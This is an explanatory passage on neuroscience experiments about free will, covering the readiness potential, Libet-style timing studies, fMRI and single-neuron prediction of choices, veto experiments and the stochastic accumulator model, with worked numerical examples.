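Suppose someone has either soup or salad for lunch, choosing soup on 60 per cent of cold days and salad on 60 per cent of warm days. Anyone who checks the temperature at breakfast can predict the lunch with 60 per cent accuracy, even though the person has not decided yet and the weather only makes one choice somewhat more likely.

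Early activity in the frontopolar cortex could be a bias of this kind. But one would see the same accuracy if the brain had already settled one choice in five. Out of 100 presses, the program would get those 20 right and guess half of the other 80:

20 + (0.5 × 80) = 60

Alternatively, the brain may settle every choice 7 seconds ahead, and the scanner may detect it only imprecisely. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. But a bias seems quite likely in this task, because people had no reason to prefer either button, so even a slight leaning could affect which one they pressed.

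Soon and colleagues also ran a version in which people had to choose at a set moment. Frontopolar patterns predicted the choice while people were making it, so the researchers suggested that the decision might first form there. But those people were choosing consciously, so people in the main experiment may also have been briefly aware of leaning towards one button without counting that as deciding. Bode and colleagues checked for such thoughts with a questionnaire, and nobody reported thinking about the decisions between trials. However, people filled it in after the whole scanning session, when they could easily have forgotten a passing inclination.

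### Predicting a press from the one before

People are bad at behaving randomly, so their earlier choices can help predict the next one. Soon and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding 24 of their 36 volunteers, whose presses were too unbalanced. Even a person who passes such a test can be fairly predictable. In an example from Lages and Jaworska, someone presses left 12 times and right 20 times. A program that always predicts "right" is correct on 20 of the 32 presses, or 62.5 per cent.

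Soon and colleagues had also analysed equal numbers of left and right presses, which rules out that simple strategy. But the presses before the selected ones could still be unbalanced, and traces of them might remain in the brain. To test how well the previous press predicted the next, Lages and Jaworska gave 20 students the same task without a scanner. For the 12 students who would have passed the original test of balance, the previous press alone gave 61.6 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the brain scans. Among 19 of the 20 students, accuracy was 55.4 per cent, which was not reliably above chance.

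In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), Soon, Allefeld and colleagues replied that the two figures could be similar without having the same source. They accepted that in their own data, the previous press predicted the next one with 62 to 64 per cent accuracy. But they argued that if the scanner was only picking up activity left over from the previous press, the scans should reveal that press much better than the next one.

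A calculation shows how much better. Suppose people repeat or switch predictably enough for one press to predict the next 62 per cent of the time, and the program identifies the previous press correctly with probability *q*. It will then predict the next press correctly with probability

0.62*q* + 0.38(1 − *q*)

which equals 0.60 only if *q* is about 0.92. The scans would therefore have to identify the previous press more than nine times out of ten. When Soon and colleagues trained the program to do so, it found no reliable information about the previous press.

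This convincingly answers the objection that the program was only detecting an old choice. It does not rule out a subtler influence from earlier trials, since a person who has just pressed right several times may start to favour left. Soon and colleagues agree that the brain's activity on one trial must affect the next in some way. Such a leaning would be a real cause of the choice, but it would not mean that the person had decided.

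### Single neurons before the urge to move

A scanner that takes one picture every two seconds is too slow to follow the last moments before a movement. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in their brains. The patients watched a clock like Libet's, pressed a key when they felt the urge, and reported W, which they placed an average of 193 milliseconds before the press.

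The researchers recorded 1,019 "neurons", but only 323 were clearly single cells, and the rest were signals that probably combined several neighbouring cells. Of the 760 in the medial frontal lobe, which includes areas involved in preparing movements, 128 changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before W. Some fired faster and others slower, and 55 had already changed a second before W. Changes before W were about half as common in the temporal lobe.

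Fried and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish activity shortly before W from baseline activity 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before W. Guessing would again be right half the time. With 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, the program was over 80 per cent accurate 700 milliseconds before W. With 512 neurons from across the medial frontal lobe, it was nearly 90 per cent accurate 500 milliseconds before W.

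These figures are far better than those from the scans, but the tasks were different. The program had to detect that activity had moved away from its earlier level, whereas the scans were used to predict which of two buttons someone would choose. The researchers also pooled the 512 neurons from different patients and sessions, treating them as if they had been recorded at the same time. In one session where they recorded 37 neurons at once, accuracy was 73 per cent at 500 milliseconds before W.

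The program could also estimate W. It detected 98 per cent of the reported decisions, and its estimates were on average 152 milliseconds too early, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. This is impressive for such a small sample of the brain's cells, and it strongly suggests that the early activity is related to the coming movement. But every recording ended in a keypress, so the experiment could not show how often similar activity occurs when no movement follows.

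### Why a reliable signal can predict poorly

A signal that comes before nearly every movement may still be a poor predictor if it also occurs at other times. Suppose a researcher divides a recording into 1,000 short periods, of which 100 come just before a movement. The signal appears in 90 of those 100 periods, but also in 180 of the other 900.

| | Movement follows | No movement follows | Total |
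|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Signal absent | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A researcher who uses back-averaging looks only at the first column, and so finds the signal before nine out of ten movements. But someone who predicts a movement each time the signal appears will be right only 90 times out of 270, or one time in three.

Comparing the moments before a movement with an earlier baseline doesn't solve this problem, because the baseline also comes from a period that ended in a movement. It also creates another problem, because brain activity drifts slowly and moments close together tend to be more alike than moments far apart. A program can therefore learn to tell later moments from earlier ones without detecting anything specific to moving.

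A fairer test must include periods of waiting that end without a movement. In one EEG experiment, 15 people looked at photographs of nature. On some trials they pressed a button when they wanted to see the next photograph. On others the photograph changed by itself, after a delay drawn from that person's usual waiting times. The average brain activity before a press closely resembled a readiness potential and began roughly 0.5 to 1.1 seconds beforehand, depending on how the researchers measured its start. Yet a program trained to distinguish the two kinds of trial did little better than chance until about 0.1 seconds before the press.

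When the researchers compared the same activity with an earlier baseline instead, the program seemed to succeed one to two seconds sooner. It also seemed to succeed with simulated noise that contained no sign of a coming movement, so the method itself can produce at least part of the early success in such comparisons.

The experiment counts against treating the start of the readiness potential as a commitment to move. It fits better with the accumulator model, in which the commitment comes only when fluctuating activity crosses a threshold. But EEG may miss a commitment that involves only a small number of neurons, and no one has run the same test on Fried and colleagues' recordings. The program's early failure is more striking because people knew from the beginning of each trial whether they would have to press, which should have made the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart.

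EEG has also been poor at predicting *what* people will choose. Jeay Bizot (2023) had people make some decisions in advance and others at the last possible moment. Average activity began a second or more before the spontaneous presses, but a program could not predict spontaneous decisions about what to do until very close to the movement. This is compatible with the scanning experiments, because scalp electrodes cannot pick up the fine patterns that fMRI can. But the earliest predictions of a choice still rest on a small effect seen with one method.

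### Stopping after the brain has started

If the early activity doesn't commit a person to moving, they should be able to stop after it has begun. Libet proposed that they can, because they become aware of the urge in time to veto the movement. He tested this with the experiment in which people prepared to flex but knew they would not. The evidence was weak because they had no real intention to cancel.

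Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested cancellation directly in 2016. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that includes the group's own account, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people won a point if they pressed a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the computer had turned the light red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a program to detect readiness potentials, and the program then turned the light red when it predicted a movement.

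People beat the computer on about two trials in three when the red light was random, but only about one in three when it depended on their brain activity. When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active, people hardly ever moved. When it came later, they could not avoid starting the movement, though they sometimes stopped before their foot reached the button. The researchers called this limit the *point of no return* and noted that it probably varies from one movement to the next.

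The readiness potential began more than a second before the movement, so people could apparently cancel it for most of that time. But a person who sees a red light and doesn't move may have cancelled a movement, or may not have been about to make one. Such trials were about as common when the light was random as when the program controlled it.

To distinguish cancellations from false alarms, the group included trials on which the program recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of those predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved. When the light turned red that early, almost nobody moved, so the light seems to have made them stop. But green-light trials continued until the person pressed, so even a false alarm was eventually followed by a press.

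Better evidence came from a second brain signal. Certain EEG rhythms normally weaken when a person prepares to move, and the group found this weakening on the ambiguous trials when the program had triggered the light, but not when the light was random. They reasonably concluded that people had cancelled a movement on at least some of the program-triggered trials, though nobody knows how many.

### Is there time for a conscious veto?

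The point of no return leaves little time for the veto Libet proposed. If people can't stop during the last 200 milliseconds before muscle activity, they would usually become aware of the urge too late to veto it, since W usually comes no earlier than that. *Probing for Intentions* gives a shorter limit of about 130 milliseconds, from Matsuhashi and Hallett's earlier experiment, in which people had to hold back when they heard a tone. Even that limit would leave only about 20 milliseconds for a veto after Libet's corrected W of about 150 milliseconds.

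These limits may be too strict for a veto that comes from the person's own thoughts. A person has to see and recognise a red light before trying to stop, and this could take up much of the 200 milliseconds. If so, someone who changed their mind without a signal might be able to stop later. People may also become aware of their intentions earlier than W, as the experiments with typists suggest.

Libet gave the veto a special place because he thought consciousness could control a movement even if it did not start it. He suggested that a conscious veto might not need any unconscious preparation of its own. Why Evolution Is True's *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016) objects that deciding not to move is also a decision. It argues that a cancellation could have the same kind of neural causes as the original decision and that scans might predict both.

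If unconscious activity before the urge shows that the person did not consciously start the movement, similar activity before the veto should show that they did not consciously stop it. Libet would need evidence that the brain treats starting and stopping differently. The duel experiment cannot provide it, because the red light prompted the cancellation and the experiment was not designed to find out what brain activity preceded it. It does show that people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, which is important whether or not they do so consciously.

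### Choices with something at stake

All of these experiments used movements that hardly mattered to the people making them. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared unimportant choices with more important ones. According to *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), 20 people saw the names of two charities and chose one. In the consequential condition, the chosen charity could receive a donation of $20, with a further chance of $1,000. In the arbitrary condition, the two charities would share the money equally whichever one the person chose.

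A readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much smaller before the consequential ones, whether those were easy or hard. If the readiness potential can be missing when people choose for a reason, it isn't a general sign of deciding, and results about its timing in Libet's task may not apply to such choices. This directly challenges the last premise of the argument from Libet's experiment, which extends his result to decisions in general.

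Three other comparisons found no significant difference in the readiness potential. Verbaarschot and colleagues had one group play a game to save an animated whale, while another group played without a goal. Blignaut and a colleague asked people for moral judgements that they believed would, or would not, influence real criminal trials. Nann and colleagues compared a bungee jump from 192 metres with a jump of one metre. The bungee experiment had only two participants, so it could easily have missed a difference. More generally, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the signals are alike.

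Pech and colleagues found the reverse of Maoz's result in a larger experiment with 50 people. Participants chose between two options by squeezing a handgrip in the left or right hand. In the rewarded conditions, one option would earn them more money, and they had to work out which. In the arbitrary condition, neither option earned anything. The readiness potential was stronger before rewarded choices, and people described those choices as more willed. As in the donation experiment, the amount of deliberation a rewarded choice required made no difference.

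Pech and colleagues had expected the readiness potential to be the same or smaller when money was at stake, but it was larger. People also squeezed harder for rewarded choices, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people put more mental effort into decisions that matter. They also mention earlier work in which the readiness potential was larger when a task required more effort. The larger signal could therefore come from preparing a harder squeeze rather than from making a more meaningful decision.

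Maoz's result may have a similar explanation. People who care which charity gets the money may spend the seconds before the press thinking about the charities, while people with nothing to think about may attend more to the coming movement. If so, the readiness potential depends on what people do while they wait, and its absence does not show that they decide consciously. Repeating the donation experiment with handgrips, and requiring the same force for every choice, would help show whether effort explains the disagreement.

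## The readiness potential as accumulated noise, since 2012

Averaging many recordings can make random activity look like preparation. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that this effect largely produces the early part of the readiness potential. On their account, activity in the brain's movement areas rises and falls all the time, and people in Libet's task move when it happens to reach a threshold. The averaged signal starts to drift a second or more before the movement, but the brain commits to moving only when activity reaches the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

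Schurger and colleagues adapted a standard model of perceptual decisions, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence, such as the direction of moving dots, until it has enough to respond. People in Libet's task have no evidence about when to move, so they replaced the evidence with a weak, constant push, which represents the person's knowledge that they should move before too long. They mention that Eccles had an earlier version of the idea, which others ignored because it was part of his dualism.

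### How the accumulator works

The model is a *stochastic accumulator*, meaning that it adds up random input. It follows a single quantity, the level of activity *x*, which starts each trial at zero. In each short step of time,

change in *x* = *I*Δ*t* − *kx*Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

The three terms are the drift, the leak and the noise.

- Δ*t* is the length of the step, which was a thousandth of a second in the simulations.
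- *I* is the strength of the drift, the constant push towards moving (0.11).
- *k* is the strength of the leak, which pulls activity back towards zero, and pulls harder the higher it is (0.5).
- *ξ* is a new random number at each step, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- *c* sets the size of the noise (0.1).

The noise term contains a square root because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, so their combined effect grows more slowly than time does. The person moves when *x* reaches 0.298.

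Steps of a tenth of a second make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose activity has reached 0.250 and the next three random numbers are 1.0, −0.5 and 1.3.

| Step | *x* before | Drift | Leak | Noise | *x* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | +0.011 | −0.013 | +0.032 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.280 | +0.011 | −0.014 | −0.016 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.261 | +0.011 | −0.013 | +0.041 | 0.300 |

Activity passes the threshold on the third step, and the person moves. But if the third random number had been −1.3, activity would have fallen to 0.218 and the person would have kept waiting.

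Without noise, activity would climb to 0.22, where the drift and the leak balance (0.11 = 0.5 × 0.22), and stay there. Noise typically moves it about 0.1 above or below that level, so it usually reaches 0.298 before long.

### Why the average ramps up

A coin game shows how a smooth ramp can come from random steps. A player gains a point for heads, loses one for tails, and stops on reaching 3 points. The player can reach 3 on exactly the fifth toss in three equally likely ways.

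| Tosses | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, then four heads | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heads, tails, then three heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two heads, tails, then two heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average climbs from the first toss and gets steeper towards the end, like an upside-down readiness potential. But the first toss did not determine how any game would end, and in one of the games it was tails. The average rises because the table includes only games that ended at 3. If it included every game played, the average would stay at zero.

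An experimenter who averages brain activity backward from a movement makes the same kind of selection. Just before the crossing, activity must have been close to the threshold, because it changes only slightly from one moment to the next. Further back it could have been almost anywhere, so the average there is near its usual level. With the leak that Schurger and colleagues used, the influence of earlier activity fades over a couple of seconds, about as long as the readiness potential lasts. If activity at each moment were independent of activity the moment before, the average would stay flat and then jump at the crossing.

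The build-up in the average therefore starts early, even though nothing in particular happened in the brain at that time. This might also explain why researchers find a similar build-up, lasting one to two seconds, before crayfish start to walk. Schurger and colleagues suggest that such slow fluctuations are common to the nervous systems of very different animals.

### Waiting times and unexpected clicks

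Schurger and colleagues tested the model with 16 people who did 50 trials of Libet's task. They chose the drift, leak and threshold that best matched how long people waited before pressing. Keeping those values, they lined up the simulated trials at the moment each crossed the threshold and averaged the activity before it. The resulting curve closely matched the average readiness potential of the 14 people who had one, from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press (*r*² = 0.96). This match is more impressive than a direct fit to the curve would be, because they had set the values without using the EEG.

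Some of the behaviour did not fit the model, in which every trial is independent. Each of a person's waits tended to resemble the one before, and people slightly preferred to press when the spot was in the lower half of the clock. So habit or strategy had some influence on when they moved.

The same people then did 150 more trials, in some of which they heard a click and had to press immediately. The clicks came at random times, so nobody could prepare for a particular one. If activity is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold.

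For each person, the researchers compared the fastest third of responses with the slowest third. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fast responses. A movement that someone else triggered could therefore have something like a readiness potential before it.

The researchers asked people to say "coincidence" if they had already been about to move, which could have explained the fast responses, and excluded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. Fast responses also came no later in the trial than slow ones, so a readiness that grew as people waited did not explain the difference. Someone could still argue that people unconsciously start and stop preparing several times in each trial, but Schurger and colleagues reply that this is essentially their own view in different words.

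### What follows for the 1983 argument

The first premise of the argument from Libet's 1983 experiment is that the start of the readiness potential marks the decision to move. If the model is right, that premise is false, because an early fluctuation helps determine when the person moves, but a very similar one could fade without any movement. Schurger and colleagues would keep the word "decision" for the moment when brain activity crosses the threshold.

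The gap between the brain's decision and the felt urge, which made Libet's result surprising, then almost disappears. People in the 2012 experiment reported first feeling the urge to move (W) an average of 152 milliseconds before the press, and Schurger and colleagues put the threshold crossing at about 150. They suggest that people feel the urge late because the brain commits to moving only then.

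The agreement is less striking than it looks, because Schurger and colleagues chose the 150-millisecond figure in advance rather than deriving it from the model. They chose it partly because the lateralised readiness potential was growing fastest then. The model fitted about as well when they put the threshold crossing 100 or 200 milliseconds before the press. They also say that their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations.

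### A straight ramp fits too

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has directly measured the random fluctuations that supposedly produce the readiness potential. They show that a model with no fluctuations during the trial can account for the readiness potential about as well.

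In this rival model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*, each trial begins with a random starting level and a random slope, and activity then rises in a straight line. Suppose activity starts at 2,000 and the threshold is 6,000. If it rises by 1,000 a second, the person moves after four seconds, and if it rises by 2,000 a second, the person moves after two. With slopes that vary between trials, the model produces realistic waiting times and matches the readiness potential well. It also predicts the result with the clicks, since people should respond faster when activity is already high.

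Straight ramps need an added assumption to reproduce the curved shape of the readiness potential, however. When Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz simulated them for *Probing for Intentions* (2025), they started the ramp 2.5 seconds into the trial because the average before a movement would otherwise have been a straight line.

The rival model doesn't support the first premise, because nothing special happens in the model when the average readiness potential seems to begin. But it does cast doubt on the claim that the brain decides late. If the slope and starting level fix the time of the movement, that time is set when the trial begins, which could be many seconds before W. The evidence does not yet favour either an early or a late decision, according to Bogler and colleagues.

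They also object to the usual description of the 2012 model, in which the drift brings activity near the threshold and noise then determines when the movement starts. In their simulations, over half of the trials ended within five seconds, while average activity was still climbing. By the time activity reached the threshold of 0.298, the drift had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about zero, and the leak had removed the excess.

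The noise averages zero and often holds activity back, which produces long waits. It accounts for all the variation in waiting times. But in a later version of the model, presented in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018), activity can reach the threshold without the noise. The drift alone would take it past the threshold in a little over two seconds, so the noise affects when the movement comes but not whether it does.

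This correction is fair, but it does little to support Libet's view. The drift is constant throughout the trial and represents an instruction that the person has consciously accepted, so it doesn't make the start of the readiness potential a decision.

### Ramps in single neurons

If the firing rates of single neurons rise steadily before each movement, the readiness potential may reflect real preparation. Fried and colleagues found that some neurons in the medial frontal lobe changed their firing rate a second or more before W. But they aligned their recordings to W, so the same selection could have produced gradual changes in the average.

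Other recordings are harder to explain this way. *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* describes neurons whose activity climbed before spontaneous eye movements. It climbed more slowly before longer waits but reached about the same level each time. A few seconds into the climb, the researchers could extend the line to predict reasonably well when the eyes would move. One would expect this from a straight ramp, though neurons that control eye movements may not work like those behind a deliberate finger movement.

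Bogler and colleagues discuss an experiment in which rats could wait for a large water reward or give up and take a smaller one. Some neurons in the rats' motor cortex carried information about how long the animals would wait, mostly around the start of the trial or before it. This suggests that something early influences when a rat gives up, though it might only be the rat's expectation of when the large reward would come.

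*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) also reports evidence of consistent preparation in people. Participants waiting for a target either chose when to skip ahead or skipped on instruction. The EEG became more similar from trial to trial before the skips they chose themselves, as expected if the brain prepared in the same way each time. But activity in the accumulator model also converges as it nears the threshold, so the result doesn't rule out the model.

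Gavenas and colleagues answered the objection about single neurons in 2024 with a spiking neural network, a simulation of many connected cells that each fire separate impulses. According to *Probing for Intentions*, this extension of the accumulator can explain activity before movements both in single neurons and across the network. So when a neuron's activity rises slowly, the rise need not reflect a plan. The simulation shows that fluctuations could cause this rise, but researchers would need single-trial recordings to show that they do.

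Ramping models are still used. *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control*, a 2026 study of self-paced timing, describes them as particularly successful at explaining both behaviour and brain activity. In many experiments people have to wait a few seconds before moving, and the brain might use a steady ramp to keep track of that time.

### Could a late crossing still come before awareness?

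Suppose the brain commits to a movement 150 milliseconds before the press, and the person becomes aware of this 50 milliseconds later. The decision would still begin unconsciously, as Libet thought, but the delay before awareness would be a seventh of the one he reported. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover the urge to move.

Libet's students could time a touch to within about 50 milliseconds, so it would be odd if they misjudged the time of their own decisions by several hundred. This is a reason to think the decision happens at the threshold crossing, close to the time they reported. But clock reports can be wrong by more than 50 milliseconds in either direction, so they can't show whether the crossing or the awareness of deciding comes first when the two are this close.

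*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* reports recordings from the paralysed man with an implant in his motor cortex. The firing of 8 of the 66 neurons before a movement was correlated with W, the time when he said he had intended it. One would expect about three by chance. The correlation doesn't show whether the firing or the awareness came first.

### Asking people before they move

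Another way to test whether people are aware of the build-up is to interrupt them and ask if they were preparing to move. In Matsuhashi and Hallett's early version of this method, people moved when they liked and sometimes heard a tone. If they were already preparing to move when they heard it, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise, they ignored the tone. Tones heard during preparation should therefore not be followed by movements, so there should be a dip in the number of tones at a certain time before the movements that did occur. Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated from this dip that intention began one to two seconds before movement, perhaps even before the readiness potential.

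*Probing for Intentions* points out that that figure assumes people can tell instantly whether they are preparing and that the tone does not disturb the preparation. If checking takes them 300 milliseconds, the method will place the intention 300 milliseconds too early.

*Latent awareness* (Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues, 2019) combined EEG with probes that asked people whether they had been preparing to move. A build-up like a readiness potential preceded the probes only when people reported that they had been preparing. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues later had a computer deliver probes either when it detected a readiness potential or when it detected none. People were more likely to report an intention after the computer had detected a readiness potential. Both results suggest that people have some access to the readiness potential before they move.

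Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz suspected that these studies had included movements that people could no longer stop. In the 2019 experiment, people moved at once to report that they were preparing to move. The researchers therefore couldn't distinguish someone who moved to answer the probe from someone who was already about to move. Schultze-Kraft's computer probably had a similar problem, because programs usually detect a coming movement from EEG only in the last half-second or so before it starts.

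In their own experiment, Gavenas and colleagues told people to wait about three seconds and then press a key with the right hand whenever they wanted. If a tone came first, they had to stop whatever they were doing and use the left hand to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether they had been preparing to move. If someone still pressed the key within 200 milliseconds after the tone, the researchers counted the movement as too late to stop.

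They recruited 24 people and analysed the EEG of the 20 who had a visible readiness potential.

| What happened | Average trials per person | Build-up beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Moved before any tone | 117 | Clear |
| Heard a tone too late to stop | 16 | Clear |
| Stopped and said "yes" | 20 | Very slight |
| Stopped and said "no" | 33 | Very slight |

The voltage before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. But when the researchers deliberately mixed the trials that were too late to stop with the "yes" trials, a build-up appeared before "yes", much like the one in the 2019 study.

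*Probing for Intentions* also describes a later experiment by the group that ran the 2019 study, in which people answered with the hand they were not using for the movements. The difference in the readiness potential then disappeared, which makes it quite likely that late movements produced the original result.

The new result leaves some doubt about whether people are unaware of the build-up. There were only about 20 "yes" trials per person, and the tones must have interrupted people at different times before the movement, which would blur any build-up. People also had to wait about three seconds before pressing and pressed after four on average, so some may have been timing the interval instead of waiting for an urge.

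"Yes" became more common as the wait went on, so their answers were not just guesses. A weakening of EEG rhythms at 12 to 20 cycles a second over the motor cortex also seemed to accompany "yes" answers. One statistical test showed a clear difference, but another was inconclusive.

### What might people be reading?

If people could tell that they were preparing, but the readiness potential before the tone did not differ, they must have based their answers on something else. Gavenas and colleagues simulated several possibilities. There should have been a build-up before "yes" if an unconscious decision started the readiness potential and people could report it from then on, or if people judged by how high activity was when the tone came.

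The best match was a stochastic accumulator in which people judge by whether activity rises or falls just after the tone. Each random step hardly depends on the earlier ones, so activity before the tone looks almost the same in "yes" and "no" trials. On this account, people are not continuously aware of their preparation before the question prompts them to check on it.

The simulation matched the EEG before the tone, but so did one in which the answers were unrelated to the readiness potential. The researchers' preferred model also predicts different slopes after the tone. They did not see these, possibly because the brain's response to the tone hid them. The model is plausible but has little direct support.

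Huang and colleagues, however, found a stronger negative drift before "yes" answers in their typing experiment, even after excluding cases in which people seemed unable to stop typing. They also worked out which hand would have typed first, based on the word each person said they had been about to type. Before "yes" answers, activity had already begun to shift towards the side of the brain that controls that hand. This suggests that people had begun preparing a particular hand before they were aware of the intention, although the shift was small and no longer statistically significant in a check on 20 of the 26 people.

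The drift before "yes" answers could also reflect having found a word rather than awareness of an intention. This alternative explanation doesn't apply to a key-press task, because participants don't have to find a word.

The sliding-block puzzle experiment in *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* had a result closer to that of Gavenas and colleagues. A negative voltage began about 600 milliseconds before each move and was about as large for moves people were aware of as for those they weren't. It was further back on the head than a typical readiness potential, so the comparison is only approximate.

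### An ingredient of the report

*Tuning into the brain* (2025) analyses together five earlier experiments by the same researchers. They argue that the readiness potential is one of the last stages of brain activity before a movement, which makes it a useful source of information for someone who has to report an intention. They think it can contribute to the report and, in some experiments, may even trigger it, but they don't regard it as the cause of the movement or of the experience of intending.

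People might rely on the readiness potential when it is strong and the task directs their attention to it, and on other clues when it is weak. This could explain why some experiments find a link and others don't. But because the hypothesis fits both results, neither supports it much. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which tasks should make people rely on the readiness potential.

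If the hypothesis is right and people use the brain activity to produce their report, then W and the start of that activity are not independent, which undermines Libet's comparison of the two. At least some of the activity would then have to come before the report, whenever the experience itself occurred.
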